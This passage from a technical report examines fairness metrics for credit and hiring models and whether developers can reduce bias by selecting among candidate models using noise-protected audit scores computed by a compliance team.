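The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but it limits differences between groups and does not hide anything. In the example with four groups, the largest ratio is 70/30, so d is about 0.85. A model that meets the limit for all the intersections also meets it for any smaller set of the attributes, including each one alone. With ten attributes, an auditor can therefore check 1,024 groups instead of 59,048.

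Ratios are unstable in small groups. If a bank approves none of the 5 people in a group, no finite d is large enough. According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), the inventors of differential fairness deal with this by combining the data with a prior assumption about each group's rate. This makes the estimate steadier, but the result for a very small group depends largely on the assumption.

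Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study a score for several groups at once, the largest gap between any two of them:

μ = max over i, j of [ P(Ŷ = 1 | group i) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group j) ]

For the bank's four groups, μ is 40 points. The auditor chooses which people to test the model on and learns how its treatment of different groups compares. The method still works if the company falsifies some answers to look fairer, as long as it does not do so too often. It is meant to keep the company's model secret, but the auditor has to know everyone's group. If a compliance team added noise to each gap to hide people's groups, the largest noisy gap would tend to overstate the largest true one.

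### Individual fairness

Individual fairness means that a model treats similar people similarly. Fioretto and colleagues give the usual condition:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

The left side measures how differently the model treats two people, and the right side measures how different they are. For example, a bank might define the distance between two applicants as the difference in their chances of repaying. If those chances are 49% and 51%, their probabilities of approval could then differ by at most 2 percentage points. An ordinary 50% cut-off breaks this rule by refusing the first applicant and approving the second.

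The condition doesn't mention anyone's group, so a concealing method may have nothing to hide. But the distance is hard to choose. If supervisors gave women unfairly low ratings, a distance based on ratings would treat equally good men and women as different, and a model that repeated the bias could satisfy the condition. To discover this, somebody would have to compare ratings with actual performance by sex, which again requires the protected attribute.

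Individual fairness also does not guarantee equal results across groups. Fioretto and colleagues cite a proof that it leads to statistical parity if the groups are similar enough under the chosen distance. If the groups are less similar than that, a model can satisfy individual fairness and still have a large gap in approval rates.

Zero-knowledge proofs can make individual fairness easier to check. They let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *FairProof* (2024) uses them to give each customer a certificate. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the certificate confirms the model's output for that customer and a lower bound on how fair the model is around that customer's data. Because the certificate concerns a real person, the company cannot pass by choosing favorable test data. But it provides no guarantee before the company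 starts using the model, and the tests covered only small neural networks and tabular data.

Other zero-knowledge systems are built for larger models or for group metrics. *FairZK* (2025) produced a proof of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, using the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, which lets a company prove that its gap between groups is small after adjusting its thresholds. Both systems are designed to keep the company's model secret. A bank could use them alongside a method that conceals applicants' attributes, but not in place of it.

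### Counterfactual fairness

As a formula, counterfactual fairness requires

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ(a′) is the decision that a person with features x and attribute a would get if their attribute were a′. To calculate it, an auditor needs a causal model of how the attribute affects the features.

In the earlier interview example, the extra point for men makes it unfair to hire everyone who scores at least 6.5, because a man who scores 7 would have scored 6 as a woman. But the same scores could arise if the interviewers were honest and the men in the sample were one point better on average. The rule would then be fair by this definition, provided being male had not caused the difference. An audit based only on scores and sex cannot distinguish these situations, whether or not it uses encryption.

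Even with an agreed causal model, results for individuals could reveal their attributes. Suppose a developer knows that an applicant scored 6 and was refused a job, and asks whether a change of sex would change the decision. The answer is yes for a woman, who would have scored 7 as a man and got the job, but no for a man, who would have scored 5 as a woman and still been refused. The developer can therefore work out the applicant's sex from the answer. A compliance team could safely report only an average over many people, with noise added.

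### Metrics and frameworks compared

| Metric | Attribute-Conceal | *Blind Justice* | LinkedIn | Other partial solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Proved for two groups | Implemented as a ratio | Formula given | OATH, for groups' gaps; hides the model |
| Equal opportunity | Laplace bound stated without proof | Expected to follow | Not deployed | Private correction methods |
| Equalized odds | Said to extend | Expected to follow | Only a related false positive measure | Private correction methods |
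| Predictive parity | Said to extend | Defined, but not expected to follow | Not covered | None |
| Ranking quality | Not covered | Not covered | Deployed | None |
| Calibration by group | Not covered | Not covered | Designed, not deployed | Private calibration for a whole population |
| Intersecting groups | Not covered | Several attributes, but not their intersections | Six racial groups, but no intersections | Ajarra and Basu; hides the model |
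| Individual fairness | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | *FairProof*; hides the model |
| Counterfactual fairness | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | None |

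## Can developers reduce bias using only concealed audit scores?

Hamman and colleagues conclude that their work offers "a potential resolution to the continuing debate" over using protected attributes in training, but they do not explain how. Adding noise to a score does not make a model fairer, so the claim seems to rest on their earlier remark that developers can use the scores to decide which models to deploy or discard.

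Developers could train several models without protected attributes and drop any that are not accurate enough. The compliance team would send back a noisy fairness score for each of the others, and the developers would deploy the one that looks fairest. This would give people who want to reduce disparities a fairer model, while also satisfying people who want to keep data on race from developers. Hamman and colleagues did not test whether the scores would lead anyone to choose a fairer model.

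### Why equally accurate models can differ

The route can work only if models of similar accuracy have different gaps between groups. Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B apply for loans, and 30 in each group would repay. Two models each make 20 mistakes:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused | 10 in B | 5 in A, 5 in B |
| Defaulters approved | 10 in A | 5 in A, 5 in B |
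| Approval rate in A | 80% | 60% |
| Approval rate in B | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The first model has a gap of 40 percentage points and the second has none, because its mistakes fall on different people. Researchers call the existence of many equally good models "model multiplicity". Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that because of multiplicity, a system with a disparate impact almost always has a less discriminatory alternative that performs equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) says that developers can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with some effort, but that the least discriminatory one is hard to find.

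Equal accuracy may not satisfy a lender, since approving a defaulter usually costs more than refusing somebody who would have repaid. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, therefore require an alternative to be no worse on either kind of mistake. Model 2 passes this test. Their search either finds a less discriminatory linear model or proves that none exists, and it found alternatives in several consumer finance tasks. But it needs everyone's group, so a compliance team could run it but developers without the attributes could not.

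### How much the gap varies in practice

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about 4 million models on three public datasets to see what a firm could gain just by retraining. For a given dataset and type of model, the gap in the rate of favourable decisions between White people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5.

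The 20 points are the distance between the extremes of some 225,000 models. A developer who trains five should expect much less. The table shows the results for mortgage applications in New York. The fourth column estimates the gap after choosing the best of five models using exact scores, assuming that the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution. The last column shows the average gap when the developers instead used race in training to impose a limit of 20 points:

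| Type of model | Average accuracy | Average gap (standard deviation) | Best of five | Limit in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.4% | 30.0 (2.1) | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| Random forest | 74.8% | 19.2 (5.2) | 13.2 | 16.4 |
| Gradient boosted trees | 78.0% | 19.4 (1.3) | 17.9 | 17.7 |

On these figures, selection can do about as well as a loose limit in training, and for random forests it does better. A stricter limit would probably have reduced the gaps further. Switching from logistic regression to boosted trees helps more than retraining either model and also improves accuracy. Developers who want a useful choice should therefore vary the type of model and the features as well as the random starting point.

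Real lenders may gain less from retraining because models trained on more data tend to vary less. Hays and colleagues used samples of 3,000 records, while lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions. They also found that after about 60 models, each new one improved the expected result by only hundredths of a percentage point.

Firms also differ in how much accuracy they would give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three common standards. An alternative may have to come within one or two percentage points of the original model, fall within the original's margin of error, or beat an earlier version of the firm's system. In Black and colleagues' interviews with US lenders, a few people described choosing the fairest of thousands of models within a tolerance of 1–2%. Others said their firms accepted no loss. One interviewee found this inconsistent, because firms may let a model's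 performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it.

Most of the lenders' searches were much simpler. In these, the lenders removed one feature at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the gap shrank. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models.

### Choosing among five models with noisy scores

Suppose a bank has five sufficiently accurate models with true statistical parity gaps of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 points. The compliance team adds independent Cauchy noise to each score, as Attribute-Conceal does, and the developers choose the model whose score is closest to zero. Half of the errors are larger than the noise scale. The developers would choose each model this often:

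| True gap (points) | Noise scale of 1 point | Noise scale of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30% |
| 6 | 21% | 25% |
| 8 | 7% | 19% |
| 10 | 3% | 15% |
| 12 | 2% | 11% |

Developers choose the wrong model 33% of the time with the smaller noise and 70% of the time with the larger. With the smaller noise, they still get most of the benefit, since the chosen model's true gap averages 5.0 points, compared with 8 for a random choice. With the larger noise, the average is 7.1, so the scores help little. Cauchy noise is especially bad for this purpose because one extreme error can spoil the comparison. With normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 1 point, developers would choose the wrong model only about 8% of the time.

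The five models in this example are also easier to tell apart than many real ones. Among five boosted-tree models from the mortgage data, the largest and smallest gaps would typically differ by only about 3 points.

In the earlier example with groups of 100 and 900, a noise scale of 7 points means a total epsilon of 5 for the five queries, which is weak protection. If the queries share a total epsilon of 1, the scale is 57 points and the choice is practically random. To reduce the scale to 1 point with the same total epsilon of 1, the bank would need about 3,300 people in the smaller group and 30,000 in the larger. Large lenders may have that many test records, but few could use this method for a small group.

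Fagan would count a model as less discriminatory if it approved just one more divorced applicant. The noise in concealed scores would keep developers from detecting such a small improvement.

The compliance team could name the best model instead of sending five scores. For each model, it would calculate the difference between the number of approvals in the smaller group and the number expected if both groups had the same approval rate. It would then add Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε to the absolute value of each difference and announce only which model had the lowest result. Changing one person's group changes each difference by at most 1. This standard technique, known as "report noisy max" when the highest value wins, uses the same ε however many models there are.

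With groups of 100 and 900 and a total epsilon of 1, this noise is equivalent to a scale of 2.2 points in the gap. The wrong model would be selected about 38% of the time, compared with almost 80% if the team used Attribute-Conceal to send all five scores. The developers would not learn the size of the selected model's gap, but they seldom need it to choose a model.

### Choosing repeatedly on one test set

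The winning score usually understates the model's true gap, because a model is more likely to win when noise makes its gap look smaller. In the example with a noise scale of 7 points, half of the winning scores are within 3 points of zero, although no model has a true gap below 4. A bank that reported the winning score as its model's gap would mislead its regulator, perhaps unknowingly.

The same thing happens without privacy noise, because a test set is only a sample of the people a model will be used on. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, compare it to trying many statistical analyses and reporting only the one with a striking result. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women, randomly splitting the data into training and test sets ten times. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.1 points, while the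 other three averaged between 9.0 and 10.6. But in one of the ten splits, logistic regression had a gap of 6.7 points and looked the fairest of the four. On German Credit, its average gap was 9.2 points and its smallest was 0.8.

A firm could exploit this by testing until it got a flattering result. It could also choose the wrong model by accident if it tested each model only once. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that firms record all the analyses they run and register their fairness tests in advance. They also point out that averaging over several splits of the data would have exposed the problem with logistic regression.

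With concealed scores, each repeated test on the same people uses more of the privacy budget. A compliance team could instead reserve a second set of people only for scoring the selected model. Because no one would be in both sets, the second test would not use the first set's budget. But splitting the data leaves fewer people from the smaller demographic group in each test, which increases both sampling error and privacy noise.

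Even a good second test cannot show that a model will stay fair elsewhere. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained models on one part of Boston and tested them on another, the gap rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points for logistic regression, but only from 1.1 to 2.7 points for the support vector machine.

### Is choosing a model by its score a use of the attribute?

The main objection to calling this a resolution is that developers who choose a model by its group score still use protected attributes to build it, even though they never see those attributes. Choosing by these scores can reduce the gap only because the scores depend on people's groups.

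Selection also solves much the same problem as training with a fairness constraint. With L(h) for a model's error and G(h) for its gap, the developers

choose h from {h₁, …, hₘ} to minimise |G(h)|, subject to L(h) ≤ the largest acceptable error

Constrained training searches a much larger set of models than selection does, and usually limits the gap while minimising the error. If developers try thousands of models and use the scores to decide what to try next, selection becomes a slow form of training. Someone who thinks lenders should never aim for a particular racial result has no reason to prefer selection to constrained training. The Supreme Court's warning against doing indirectly what the law forbids directly supports the same conclusion.

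The opposing argument is that selection is ordinary product testing. The developers built every candidate to predict repayment, and none of them takes race as an input. If several are equally accurate, the bank has to choose one, and it has no particular reason to prefer the first one it trained. An applicant rejected under the chosen model might have got a loan under another, but no applicant is entitled to the result of a particular random starting point. Audits would also have little purpose if firms could never act on the findings.

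Some compliance departments accept this distinction. An engineer told Black and colleagues that the legal and compliance staff at one firm approved a search that used demographic data only to measure models after training. But a lawyer at another firm said that people in the industry did not think they could use demographics in building a model, even to reduce discrimination.

Selecting a model by its audit scores uses the protected attribute, but that use can be very limited. If developers train five models before they see any scores, the attribute can affect only which of the five they deploy. That choice contains at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information about the test group, and a choice among 1,000 models contains at most about 10 bits. A fairness penalty, by contrast, uses people's groups to adjust the model throughout training. The case for calling selection "testing" is much stronger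 when developers fix the list of models in advance than when they keep changing the models in response to the scores.

In the United States, a rejected applicant could argue that the bank chose its model because of race. The bank would have a good defence if the court saw the choice as testing, but hiding the individual records would probably not help if the court saw it as a deliberate use of race, because the objection would be to the bank's purpose. This distinction matters less in the European Union, because Article 4a sets the same conditions for detecting bias and correcting it.

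Giving developers only concealed audit scores can satisfy people who worry that developers will misuse individual records, provided the noise is strong enough. It won't satisfy people who oppose any attempt to change a model's results for a racial group, or those who think nobody should collect the data. The compliance team still has to hold the attributes, or estimates of them, to calculate the scores. Even with an encrypted audit, people would have to supply the information or have someone infer it.
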